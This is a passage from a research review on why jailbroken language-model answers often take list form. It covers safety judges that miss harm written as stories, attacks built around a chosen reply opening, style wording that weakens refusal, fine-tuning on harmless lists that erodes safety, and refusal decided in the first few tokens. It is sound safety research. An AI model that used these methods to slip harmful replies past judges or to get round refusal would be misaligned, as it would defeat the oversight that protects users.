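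Some rubrics that researchers give judges mention steps. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave five of their eight judges a rubric under which a reply is unsafe if it contains operationally useful content. The rubric's examples are concrete steps, methods, code and recipes.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, wrote separate criteria for each of 200 harmful questions. An entity criterion describes something specific that the reply should mention, such as a material or a place. An action criterion describes a step that the reply should explain. Each question has at most three criteria of each kind, and the average is 4.3 in total. A judge checks which of them the reply meets:

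$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{criteria the reply meets}}{\text{all criteria for the question}}$$

The attack success rate is the average of these scores. For folding a paper aeroplane, there might be one entity criterion (a suitable sheet of paper) and three action criteria (the centre fold, the nose and the wings). A reply that covers everything except the wings would score 0.75, whether it was written as a numbered list, a paragraph or a story, and even if the folds were in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues considered giving extra weight to criteria that depend on one another, but many harmful questions have no clear structure of dependent criteria.

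Step order also has little effect on some other scoring methods. Wu and colleagues took 137 how-to procedures from wikiHow and rearranged the steps, either into another workable order or into one that broke a dependency between steps. Among the procedures each method had accepted in their original order, breaking a dependency changed only 1.5% of StrongREJECT's verdicts and 15.8% of JADES's. It changed 71.9% of a plain judge's verdicts, but workable reorderings also changed 26.6%, so part of that judge's sensitivity was probably instability.

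None of the six scoring methods that Mu compared requires a list. They mostly measure whether the content is specific, relevant or complete, and JailbreakRadar accepts a fictionalised answer. The methods can still favour lists indirectly, because a complete answer to a procedural request has several steps and chat models tend to number them. Selecting only successful jailbreaks can exclude most replies. In one of Mu's two datasets, which contains no outright refusals, people had labelled only 73 of 330 replies (22%) as successful. Mu doesn't report whether these replies contained more lists than the rest.

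This kind of selection can't explain the lists in much of the older literature. Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak papers published since 2022 and found that most relied on keyword matching, which doesn't check whether a reply contains steps.

### What people rate as harmful

Scoring methods might be right to favour steps if answers with clear steps really are more harmful. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Speak Easy* with ten harmful answers that all had four qualities. GPT-4 rewrote each answer into 16 versions, one for each combination of present and absent qualities, which gave 160 versions. Twenty people then judged which qualities each version had and how harmful it was. Chan and colleagues estimated each quality's separate contribution with lasso regression, which shrinks weak contributions towards zero.

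| Quality | Meaning | Weight in harm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | relevant, meaningful detail | 0.45 |
| Actionability | clear steps, with specific actions and objects | 0.11 |
| Coherence | logical connection and consistency | 0.01 |
| Conciseness | much information in few words | 0.00 |

Clear steps made an answer seem more harmful, but detail mattered about four times as much. The experiment didn't vary layout separately, and a numbered list isn't necessarily more actionable than a paragraph. The exact weights are also uncertain because the experiment used only ten original answers.

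Chan and colleagues then built a score, HarmScore, from the two qualities that mattered most. A reply containing a stock refusal phrase gets zero. For any other reply, trained models rate actionability *A* and informativeness *I* between 0 and 1, and the score is:

$$\text{HarmScore} = \sqrt{A \times I}$$

A reply with 0.9 for both informativeness and actionability scores 0.9 overall, but lowering its actionability to 0.1 cuts the overall score to 0.3. The formula gives steps the same weight as detail, although the human ratings depended much more on detail. Researchers who use it to pick out harmful replies would therefore favour instructions more strongly than the raters did.

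To check the score, 27 graduate students labelled 360 replies as harmful or not. The table shows how closely three automatic methods correlated with the students' labels, for four of the six request categories and for all six together.

| Requests | HarmScore | GPT-4o as judge | HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.762 |
| Harassment | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.518 |
| Cybercrime | 0.761 | 0.870 | 0.650 |
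| Misinformation | 0.424 | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| All six categories | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.638 |

HarmScore did well where people wanted explicit instructions. It did worst on misinformation, where users often request a finished text such as an article. A low correlation doesn't show whether its scores were too high or too low, but an article contains few steps to follow, so HarmScore probably rates some harmful articles too low.

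### Whether judges miss harmful answers in other forms

A judge can also favour lists by missing harm when the same content comes in another form. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, in a formal news tone and as stories. A person who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which replies were harmful. Eiras and colleagues then gave every version to four safety judges. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge wrongly called safe.

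| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Stories raised the share of missed harms by up to 24 percentage points, although Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. Bullet points improved every judge's overall accuracy by only one or two points. They changed the share of missed harms by at most two points in either direction, which is one reply out of 50. HarmBench's classifier improved because it flagged fewer harmless replies.

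The judges therefore seem to be biased against stories much more than towards lists. If half of a model's harmful replies were bullet points and half were stories, these error rates imply that bullet points would make up 50% to 63% of the replies recognised as harmful, depending on the judge. When bullet points were compared with the news versions, which are closer to ordinary prose, only HarmBench's classifier showed a difference of more than two replies out of 50.

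The comparison with the original replies may understate the effect of layout, because many of those replies were probably lists already, and turning a numbered list into bullet points would change little. Eiras and colleagues took the replies from JailbreakBench, and more than half of the successful JailbreakBench replies in Wu and colleagues' sample were ordered procedures.

More recent evidence suggests that some judges do not count stories as compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight judges sorted the same 900 replies from a small Qwen model into refusals, evasions, compliances and gibberish. Their instructions were to judge substance over form, but also described an evasion as a reply that retreats into fiction or a general overview without actionable detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, found 26 compliant replies to attacks with a fictional setting.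 One judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed on all 26. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B agreed on only two each, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on none.

Some of the same judges did better when the attack used example answers instead of fiction. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference on 8 of 10 such replies and Gemma 2 9B on 4. Llama 3.1 8B had a broader problem, recognising only 8 of the 152 compliant replies of all kinds. The reference judge is also imperfect, since human readers found more compliance than it did. The results also depend on the evasion category, which a safe-or-unsafe choice would not include. Still, a researcher using one of these small judges to score replies would miss nearly all the harmful stories.

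Tone alone has a smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half refusals, and added nine fixed texts before or after them. Five of the texts added only tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark. Together, these five reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% of those from Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% of those from each of the other language-model judges. The largest effect of a single tone-only text was 4.8%. Zhou and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because the effects did not pass a strict test for a consistent direction.

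The four texts that also made a new claim had larger effects. A short refusal placed before an unchanged harmful answer reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. With a different grading prompt that focused on content, the refusal reversed only 1.7%. Rewording the instructions can therefore make a judge much less sensitive to form.

The experiment doesn't test layout, because the added texts left the body and format of each reply unchanged. It offers only a hint that prose is harder to judge. The most effective text for each judge, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, caused many errors on disinformation but none on the small group of replies about malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both judges are more reliable when harmful content resembles code than when it is prose.

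Models that judge general answer quality show a much clearer preference for formatting than safety judges do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose the version with Markdown formatting in 57% of 30 pairs with identical content. Four of the five model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%. These models were choosing the better answer, not deciding whether an answer was harmful, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety judges. If safety judges had an equally strong preference, Eiras and colleagues' bullet points would probably have made a larger difference.

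The choice of scoring method could still affect the share of lists considerably, because judges disagree about many replies. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 prompts with a single judge model, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing changed the harmful share by up to 20.1 points. It is unknown whether the replies judged harmful under only some prompts were more often lists.

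### How attack design shapes the answer

Many automated attacks start with a chosen opening for the reply and search for an input that makes the model likely to produce it. Since a model writes each token in light of the earlier ones, the opening affects the form of what follows. Among compliant replies, the share of lists is:

$$P(\text{list}) = q \, P(\text{list} \mid \text{opening}) + (1 - q) \, P(\text{list} \mid \text{no such opening})$$

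Here *q* is the share of compliant replies that begin with the chosen opening. Suppose the opening promises instructions, and a list follows it 90% of the time but appears in 40% of other compliant replies. If the attack raises *q* from 10% to 80%, the share of compliant replies containing a list rises from 45% to 80%. A collection of answers from such attacks would contain many lists partly because the attackers aimed for them.

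Zhu, Amos and colleagues found in *AdvPrefix* (2024) that the choice of opening also affects how complete and on-topic the answers are. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), Li, Fung and colleagues report more successes after retrying failed requests with differently structured openings, including list-like ones. They measured this gain by keyword matching, so some of it may not be real compliance.

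The gain also reflects both the new openings and the extra attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, retrying the failures once would raise the total to 51% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), even with the same opening. Hard requests would benefit less, since those that fail once are more likely to fail again. To isolate the effect of a list-like opening, researchers would need to retry the same failures an equal number of times with the original opening.

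Some attacks use a judge instead of a fixed opening. The judge scores each reply, and another model uses the score to revise the next request. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that rewrites the target model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the scores mislead the attacker. The defence reduced the success of all seven attacks tested on GPT-4o. For one of them, rewriting only the first reply reduced success substantially.

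A judge's preferences can affect both which requests an attack goes on to make and which replies count at the end. If a judge gave higher scores to replies with clear steps, the attack would tend to favour requests that produce such replies. Gong and colleagues did not test whether this happens with lists, but their results show that changing the wording of a reply can redirect an attack even when the meaning stays the same.

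### What selection can and cannot explain

Selection probably increases the number of lists among recorded jailbreaks, but there is little reason to think it is the main cause. Ordinary chat answers contain many lists that no jailbreak judge selected. Wu and colleagues also found that ordered procedures were more common in the collections with human labels, which gives no sign that automatic scoring creates the pattern, although the requests may also have differed between collections.

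A direct test would take a large set of replies that people had labelled as compliant and compare the share of lists in the whole set with the share among the replies each judge accepted. A judge that favours lists would accept a larger proportion of them than of equally harmful prose. The test should exclude replies from attacks with a chosen opening, or analyse them separately, so that the attack's effect on format isn't mistaken for bias in the judge.

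Scoring happens after the model has written its reply, so even a strong preference for lists in scoring could affect how many lists researchers record but not whether the model refuses. A chosen opening acts earlier and might well affect compliance, but that would be an effect on the model, separate from any selection of replies.

However, biased scoring can make it look as if a format weakens refusal when it doesn't. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests twice, once with an instruction to answer in bullet points and once as a story, and complies with 40 each time. A judge with the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found for HarmBench's classifier would detect harm in about 34 of the 40 lists and 26 of the 40 stories. Ignoring false alarms, the measured attack success rate would be 34% for lists and 26% for stories, although the model refused equally often. Anyone who claims that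 asking for a list weakens refusal therefore needs to count refusals directly, or check that the judge detects harm equally well in both formats.

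## Third view: list requests weaken refusal

Asking for a list may itself make a model less likely to refuse, which would make lists common among jailbroken answers. Suppose half of 100 harmful requests ask for a list, and a model complies with 30% of those and 20% of the rest. It gives 15 answers to the list requests and 10 to the others, so 60% of its compliant answers respond to list requests. A general habit of answering in lists can't explain such a difference in compliance.

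The usual explanation is that post-training contains many harmless requests for lists, paired with answers, and perhaps few harmful ones. A model may therefore learn to treat the wording of a list request as a sign that the request is harmless.

### How a style could come to signal harmlessness

A spurious correlation is a feature that accompanies the right answer in training without being a reason for it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed that language models can learn such correlations from grammar. They trained OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. When the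 researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Meaning still mattered somewhat, since random words in the right pattern produced that answer only 13% of the time.

In a separate test, Shaib and colleagues found that wording typical of training data without refusals made OLMo 2 7B refuse harmful requests less often. Wording from mathematics data had mixed effects.

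Models with safety training also make the reverse error, sometimes refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim attribute part of this to formulaic safety examples, which can encourage a model to rely on surface cues instead of meaning. A model that can learn to associate some wording with harm can presumably also learn to treat other wording as a sign that a request is harmless.

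Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. If a model treats the subject and the style of a request as separate pieces of evidence, the odds of refusal are:

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{subject, style})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{subject, style})} = \frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{subject})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{subject})} \times \frac{P(\text{style} \mid \text{refused})}{P(\text{style} \mid \text{answered})}$$

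The last fraction compares how common the style is among refused and answered requests in the training data. Suppose requests for lists make up 2% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones, so the fraction is 0.2. If the model would refuse a subject 90% of the time, the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Asking for a list reduces those odds to 1.8 to 1, which is a 64% chance of refusal. For a more blatant subject that the model would refuse 99% of the time, asking for a list lowers the chance only to 95%.

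The formula simplifies how real models behave, but it suggests that style should matter most for borderline subjects. It also suggests that even an uncommon style can weaken refusal if it is rarer among refused requests than among answered ones. There is little public data on this ratio. The imbalance in lists that Zhang and colleagues found in RewardBench's safety pairs was in the answers, not the requests.

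A request for a list could also weaken refusal without any learned association, through the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe. If so, any clear formatting instruction should have some effect, even one that was rare in training. But the effect of a learned association should depend on the training data, so researchers can test for it by changing the data.

### Removing the style from harmful requests

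Xiao and colleagues ran the largest test of whether style patterns affect refusal. They sent 36 chat models two versions of each of their 2,134 harmful requests: the original, and the bare subject that remained after GPT-4o had removed the style pattern. GPT-4o also judged the replies. They call the difference between the two attack success rates (ASR) inflation:

$$\text{inflation} = \text{ASR}(\text{original request}) - \text{ASR}(\text{subject alone})$$

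The success rate was higher with the style pattern for 32 of the 36 models. A paired statistical test gives *p* = 0.0002, but it treats the models as independent, and many are closely related. The effect appeared in all seven test sets, and it affected 34 models in two of them, SORRY-Bench and a medical set called MedSafetyBench. Two other judges gave very similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on GPT-4o's scoring.

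The effect varied between model families. Inflation was highest in Mistral's models, followed by those from DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and OpenAI, and was low or negative in the Gemma and Llama families. The safety data for these two families may cover more kinds of wording, or the models may refuse so consistently that style can make little difference. Xiao and colleagues give a similar explanation for XSTest, a set of blatant requests on which the average success rate was only 3%. Inflation did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and only one, GPT-4o mini, is closed, so the results may not hold for current systems.

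The experiment's main weakness is that removing the style pattern often leaves a fragment. "Give me instructions for folding a paper aeroplane" would become "fold a paper aeroplane", which is no longer clearly a request for information. A model might reply with a general remark about paper aeroplanes or ask what the user wants. If the subject were harmful, a judge would count either reply as an unsuccessful jailbreak, even though the model hadn't refused. Some of the measured inflation may therefore come from clearer requests rather than from weaker refusal, and separating the two effects would require counting refusals.

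Removing the style pattern sometimes removed content too. For example, one request about testing a drug on patients with an undiagnosed condition no longer mentioned the condition. Xiao and colleagues checked the reduced requests with a second model and reviewed 100 by hand, so major errors are probably uncommon, but a reduced request isn't always equivalent to the original.

To look for a cause, Xiao and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a model's processing of a later one. For each of the 35 open models, they took the average attention to the words of the style pattern and subtracted the average attention to the words of the subject. Models with a larger difference tended to have higher inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models identically.

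The correlation is moderate, and squaring it suggests that attention accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. Mistral's models were generally highest on both measures and Gemma's were low on both, so other differences between model families could produce much of the pattern. The correlation also disappeared on XSTest and MedSafetyBench. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's behaviour at all.

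Their evidence about training data bears more directly on the learned association. The instruction data for the OLMo models is public, so they could count how often pairs of neighbouring words from each style pattern appeared in it. Pairs from the patterns that had produced inflation appeared significantly more often than pairs from the patterns of requests that had still failed. A model may therefore be more likely to comply with a harmful request when its wording is familiar from harmless ones. But common word pairs may also make a request clearer, and the failed requests may have had more blatantly harmful subjects.

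Most of the style patterns in this experiment are unrelated to lists. Xiao and colleagues tested lists separately by adding six fixed styles to 50 harmful subjects.

| Style added to the subject | Average change in attack success rate, 36 models |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 points |
| Computer code | +3.5 points |
| Legal document | +5.1 points |
| Poem | +10.2 points |
| News story | +13.4 points |
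| Shakespearean English | +28.7 points |

Asking for a list had the smallest effect of the six, equal to 27 more successes in 1,800 replies. This is the most direct evidence on whether list requests weaken refusal in models as developers release them, and it suggests that on average they hardly do. The result also makes the problem of fragments look less serious. A list request completes a fragment as well as a poem request does, so completion alone probably can't explain the larger effects, at least for these 50 subjects.

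List wording is rare in public test sets such as AdvBench, so even a strong effect of that wording would explain few of the lists in answers to them. Requests for a tutorial, a guide or instructions are much more common and may have a similar effect, but Xiao and colleagues did not test these requests separately.

### Training a model on requests for lists

If the association comes from training data, training on more harmless requests for lists should strengthen it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training) copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers written by GPT-4o. The instructions covered the same subjects for every copy, but some copies received them as requests for lists, others as requests for poems, and others in their original varied wording. The researchers then tested each copy on the 2,134 harmful subjects in every style.

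All of this training made the model less safe, but failures rose most sharply when the training and test styles matched. Copies trained on lists became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and the same pattern held for poems, news stories and legal documents. It made little difference whether the style wording came before or after the subject. Mixing in more instructions without a style pattern largely prevented the rise.

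The association seems to involve the idea of a list and not just particular words. After training on one wording, harmful requests that asked for a list in different words still succeeded considerably more often. The increase was much smaller for requests that shared some of the training words but didn't ask for a list.

In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 harmless examples in a single style. The table shows how much the success rate rose on harmful requests in the same style.

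| Style in training and testing | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 points | +28.0 points | +7.5 points |
| Poem | +29.1 points | +39.4 points | +28.2 points |
| News story | +39.7 points | +34.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Legal document | +70.5 points | +56.7 points | +43.7 points |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 points | +13.2 points | +16.0 points |
| Computer code | +11.4 points | +36.0 points | +2.9 points |

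Training on lists made list requests clearly more effective in two of the models and slightly more effective in Gemma. But in all three models, success rates rose more for poems and much more for legal documents. The figures for Shakespearean English are low partly because more than half of those requests already succeeded on Qwen2.5 3B before the training.

These results support the learned association in general, as does the SafeStyle defence, which prevented the rise in failures by adding a few refusals in the matching style. The results don't show that ordinary post-training creates a strong association with lists, because ordinary post-training mixes many styles and includes safety examples. In the smaller experiment, training on the original varied wording raised failures the least.

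### Harmless lists as training data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, had already found that harmless lists can do unusual damage as training data. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on sets of only 100 examples, mostly from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, then tested each copy on the 520 requests in AdvBench. GPT-3.5 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. No attack succeeded before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over five runs.

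| 100 training examples | Attack success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Selected by representation | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% | 3.0 |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

The set "selected by representation" contained harmless examples that the model represented internally much like harmful ones. He et al. found that the top choices were all lists or bullet points. Training on this set weakened safety slightly more than training on openly harmful examples. It also weakened safety in three other models more than training on random examples did, although the gap was smaller in Gemma 7B (49.3% against 34.2%).

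A judge's preference for lists is unlikely to explain these results, because the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase rose from 18.7% to 94.6% with the selected set. He et al. don't report this measure for the set chosen simply because it contained lists.

The experiment with rewritten answers is the cleanest test of layout, because it kept the subjects and most of the content the same. Putting the answers in list form raised the success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This result fits poorly with the idea that the model learned to associate requests for lists with harmlessness, because the researchers changed only the answers and added no requests for lists. The requests in AdvBench also rarely ask for lists explicitly. The list form of the answers seems to have weakened refusal, however the requests were worded.

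Rewriting random answers as lists also did more damage than using examples that were lists from the start (55.5% against 39.4%). This may be because every rewritten answer had the new format, whereas He and colleagues chose the original lists by looking for certain wording in the instructions, so some of those answers may have begun in other ways. This is only a guess, because the two sets also covered different subjects.

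### Why mathematics matters

Mathematics examples raised the success rate more than lists did, even though their answers are mostly calculations and look nothing like a list of healthy snacks. If lists weakened refusal because of something peculiar to them, mathematics examples should have done no more damage than random ones. Random problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, had a similar effect to the mathematics examples, with a success rate of 41.0%, although this varied widely between runs.

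The harmful requests in the test don't ask for calculations, so an association between mathematical wording and harmlessness can't explain this result. Training on mathematics must have weakened refusal more generally, and training on lists may have done the same.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers one of several possible explanations for this general weakening. It points out that models often give nearly the same refusal to very different harmful requests. Its tests suggest that models learn such a refusal much as they learn any other fixed reply, with little connection to what the request says. Such behaviour may be easy to learn and also easy for later training to overwrite. Lists and mathematics would then be two of many kinds of training data that can overwrite it.

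Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared how harmless training and training on harmful examples change a model's parameters. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, harmless training moved the parameters steadily further in the harmful direction, and safety declined. This suggests that the problem is not limited to a few unusual formats, although it doesn't explain why lists or mathematics do more damage than random examples.

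He et al. suggest a similar reason for the difference. They compared how each type of data would change the model's parameters with how harmful examples would change them. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, lists scored 0.05, GSM8K problems 0.01 and random examples about −0.04. Lists and math problems were slightly closer to harmful data than random examples were, but the similarity was tiny. It also didn't match the size of the effect, since lists scored five times as high as GSM8K, yet the success rates after training were almost the same (39.4% and 41.0%).

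They also suggest that training on lists or calculations may make a model less likely to start its reply with an apology. The first few tokens seem to matter a great deal for refusal, so this would explain why rewriting the answers was enough, without changing the requests.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that unusual harmless examples, including very short answers, can also weaken safety. However, Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of training answers and the loss of safety in Qwen3 8B. Training on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, led to a success rate of 1.8%, the lowest of five groups.

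Wang and colleagues also cast doubt on how well similarity to harmful examples identifies risky data. They ranked harmless examples with He and colleagues' two methods, trained models on groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking, and checked whether safety improved steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. Across six combinations of model and dataset, it never did with the method based on representations, and it did once with the method that compares the changes examples would make to the model.

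The result was mixed even for Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, the combination He and colleagues used. The group ranked riskiest by representation had a success rate of 10.9%, against 1.5% for the safest, but the second group was higher than both at 14.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the supposedly safest group had a higher success rate than the riskiest (42.0% against 20.0%). These groups were ten times as large as the original sets of 100, which would dilute the effect of a few extreme examples, and they weren't sorted by layout. The findings therefore weaken the case for the selection method more than the claim that lists weaken refusal.

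### Points against poems

Comparing lists with another distinctive format can show whether any strong instruction about format weakens refusal. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one input that led models to answer point by point and another that led them to answer in verse. They added each input to 500 harmless requests to see how reliably it set the format, and to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

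| Model | Form | Harmless requests answered in that form | Attack success rate on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Points | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |

On Llama 2, the two inputs controlled the form of harmless answers about equally well, but only the input for points defeated refusal, so strong control over form was not enough by itself. On Mistral, both inputs defeated refusal. Mistral's models were also the most sensitive to style patterns in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so they may simply have weaker safety training that many kinds of input can defeat.

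The judge probably didn't miss harmful poems from Llama 2. The replies had an average harmfulness score of 1.00, the lowest possible, which means the model declined or changed the subject. The same judge counted two thirds of Mistral's replies to the poem input as successful jailbreaks, so it could detect harm in them.

The comparison still doesn't isolate layout, because the point-by-point answers that the researchers aimed for differed from the poetic ones in content as well as form. They were closer to the explanations and instructions that many harmful requests seek. The study also tested only one input for each form on each model, and neither was an ordinary request for a list or a poem. This may be why the result differs so much from that of Xiao and colleagues, who used plain wording and found that asking for a poem raised success much more than asking for a list.

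Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless examples. Attacks succeeded 72.7% of the time after training on point-by-point answers, 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on random examples.

### Whether lists are special

Lists might matter only because they are so common. Post-training favours them, and Xiao and colleagues found that the style patterns that raised jailbreak success shared more wording with the OLMo instruction data. Their training experiments also show that other styles can come to have the same effect. On this account, a model trained mostly on harmless poems would be vulnerable to requests for poems instead.

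But in the test with 50 subjects, requests for lists were the least effective in models that had had no extra training, while Shakespearean English, which must be rare in post-training data, was by far the most effective. If frequency were the main factor, lists should have been among the most effective. The odds formula is still consistent with this result, because safety data probably includes some harmful requests for lists, which would keep the ratio for lists fairly close to 1, but hardly any for Shakespearean English. Mismatched generalization would also lead us to expect this result, since safety training may not have covered such an unusual style. No one has measured how often these styles occur in the refused and answered requests of a model's training data, so this explanation is untested.

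There is better evidence that lists have a special effect when they are the answers in training data. In Xiao and colleagues' smaller experiment, training on lists caused the largest overall rise in failures, including on harmful requests in other styles. Studies by He and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues also found that list training had large effects on AdvBench requests, few of which explicitly ask for a list. Training on poems did little damage on AdvBench requests in GPT-4o, but considerable damage in Xiao and colleagues' models when the harmful request asked for a poem.

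The difference may arise because many harmful requests ask for procedures, which suit a numbered list even when the user doesn't ask for one. A model that has just learned to answer in lists can apply that habit to these requests, whereas a model that has just learned to write poems is less likely to use verse unless the request mentions it. If so, lists would be special more because they suit so many harmful requests than because they are common in training data.

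Researchers could test this by separating layout from content in the training examples. One set would explain harmless procedures in ordinary paragraphs, and another would list items that involve no procedure, such as animals or films. The cause would be practice in giving instructions if the paragraphs weakened refusal as much as numbered steps do, or the layout if the lists did.

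## Fourth view: a list opening commits the model to continue

A model may also keep complying because of what it has already written. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a heading and a first numbered item make a second item likely and a refusal less likely than it was at the start. On this view, the first few tokens mostly determine whether a model refuses, and a reply that has started as a list tends to continue as one.

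To see how large the effect could be, suppose again that safety training forbids a model from explaining how to fold a paper aeroplane, and that the model has three chances to decline.

| Point in the reply (invented numbers) | Chance of declining there | Replies that have not declined so far |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 90% | 10% |
| After a heading | 30% | 7% |
| After the first item | 10% | 6.3% |

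If *d*ₖ is the chance of declining at point *k*, the chance of passing all the points is:

$$P(\text{no refusal}) = \prod_{k} (1 - d_k)$$

Normally, 6.3% of replies get past the first item. If something makes the model begin with the heading, it skips the first point, where it is most likely to decline. Then 63% of replies get past the first item (0.7 × 0.9), ten times as many, although the model is as likely as before to decline at each later point.

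A compliant opening in prose could also commit the model to continue. Commitment would therefore make lists more common among jailbroken answers only if list openings led to complete answers more often than prose openings did. Suppose half of all compliant openings are lists, and 80% of these become complete answers, compared with 40% of the prose openings. Two thirds of the complete answers would then be lists. There is good evidence that openings affect what follows, but almost none that list openings have a stronger effect than others.

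This view also does not explain why the reply began as a list. It may have done so by chance, because of the wording of the request, or because an attacker tried to produce that opening.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma 7B began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

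They then started the corresponding base models' replies with various refusal phrases. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models have had no post-training, but they were trained on enough text to continue a refusal once it has begun. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

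To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over every token *v* that could come next:

$$D = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions of how it would continue were similar to the base model's.

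Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to explain something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and if its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful opening to recover from.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of starting Llama 2 7B Chat's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, and repeated the test.

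| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Attack success rate, original model | After the further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without such a start, the original model gave almost no harmful answers. The first five tokens produced most of the increase, and going from 20 to 40 tokens added less than a percentage point. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of attempts failed, so the start made harmful answers much more likely but did not guarantee them.

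The further training nearly removed the effect and only slightly reduced the general quality of answers. In the example Qi and colleagues print, the refusal interrupts the first numbered step of a list. A model can therefore learn to abandon a list it has begun, and the difficulty probably comes from a gap in its training.

Their results also help explain why training on harmless lists can weaken refusal. He and colleagues suggested that such training makes a model less likely to begin with an apology. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless summaries of conversations, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training while holding the model's first five tokens close to their original probabilities, the rate rose only to 3.2%. They did not try this with lists, but doing so would be a good test of He and colleagues' suggestion.

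Later work has mostly accepted this account and built defences on it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the first few tokens as decisive for the safety of the whole reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls current safety training shallow. Its defence has the model assess the request before answering, so the decision is no longer made in the opening words of the refusal.

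### Whether the opening words make the decision

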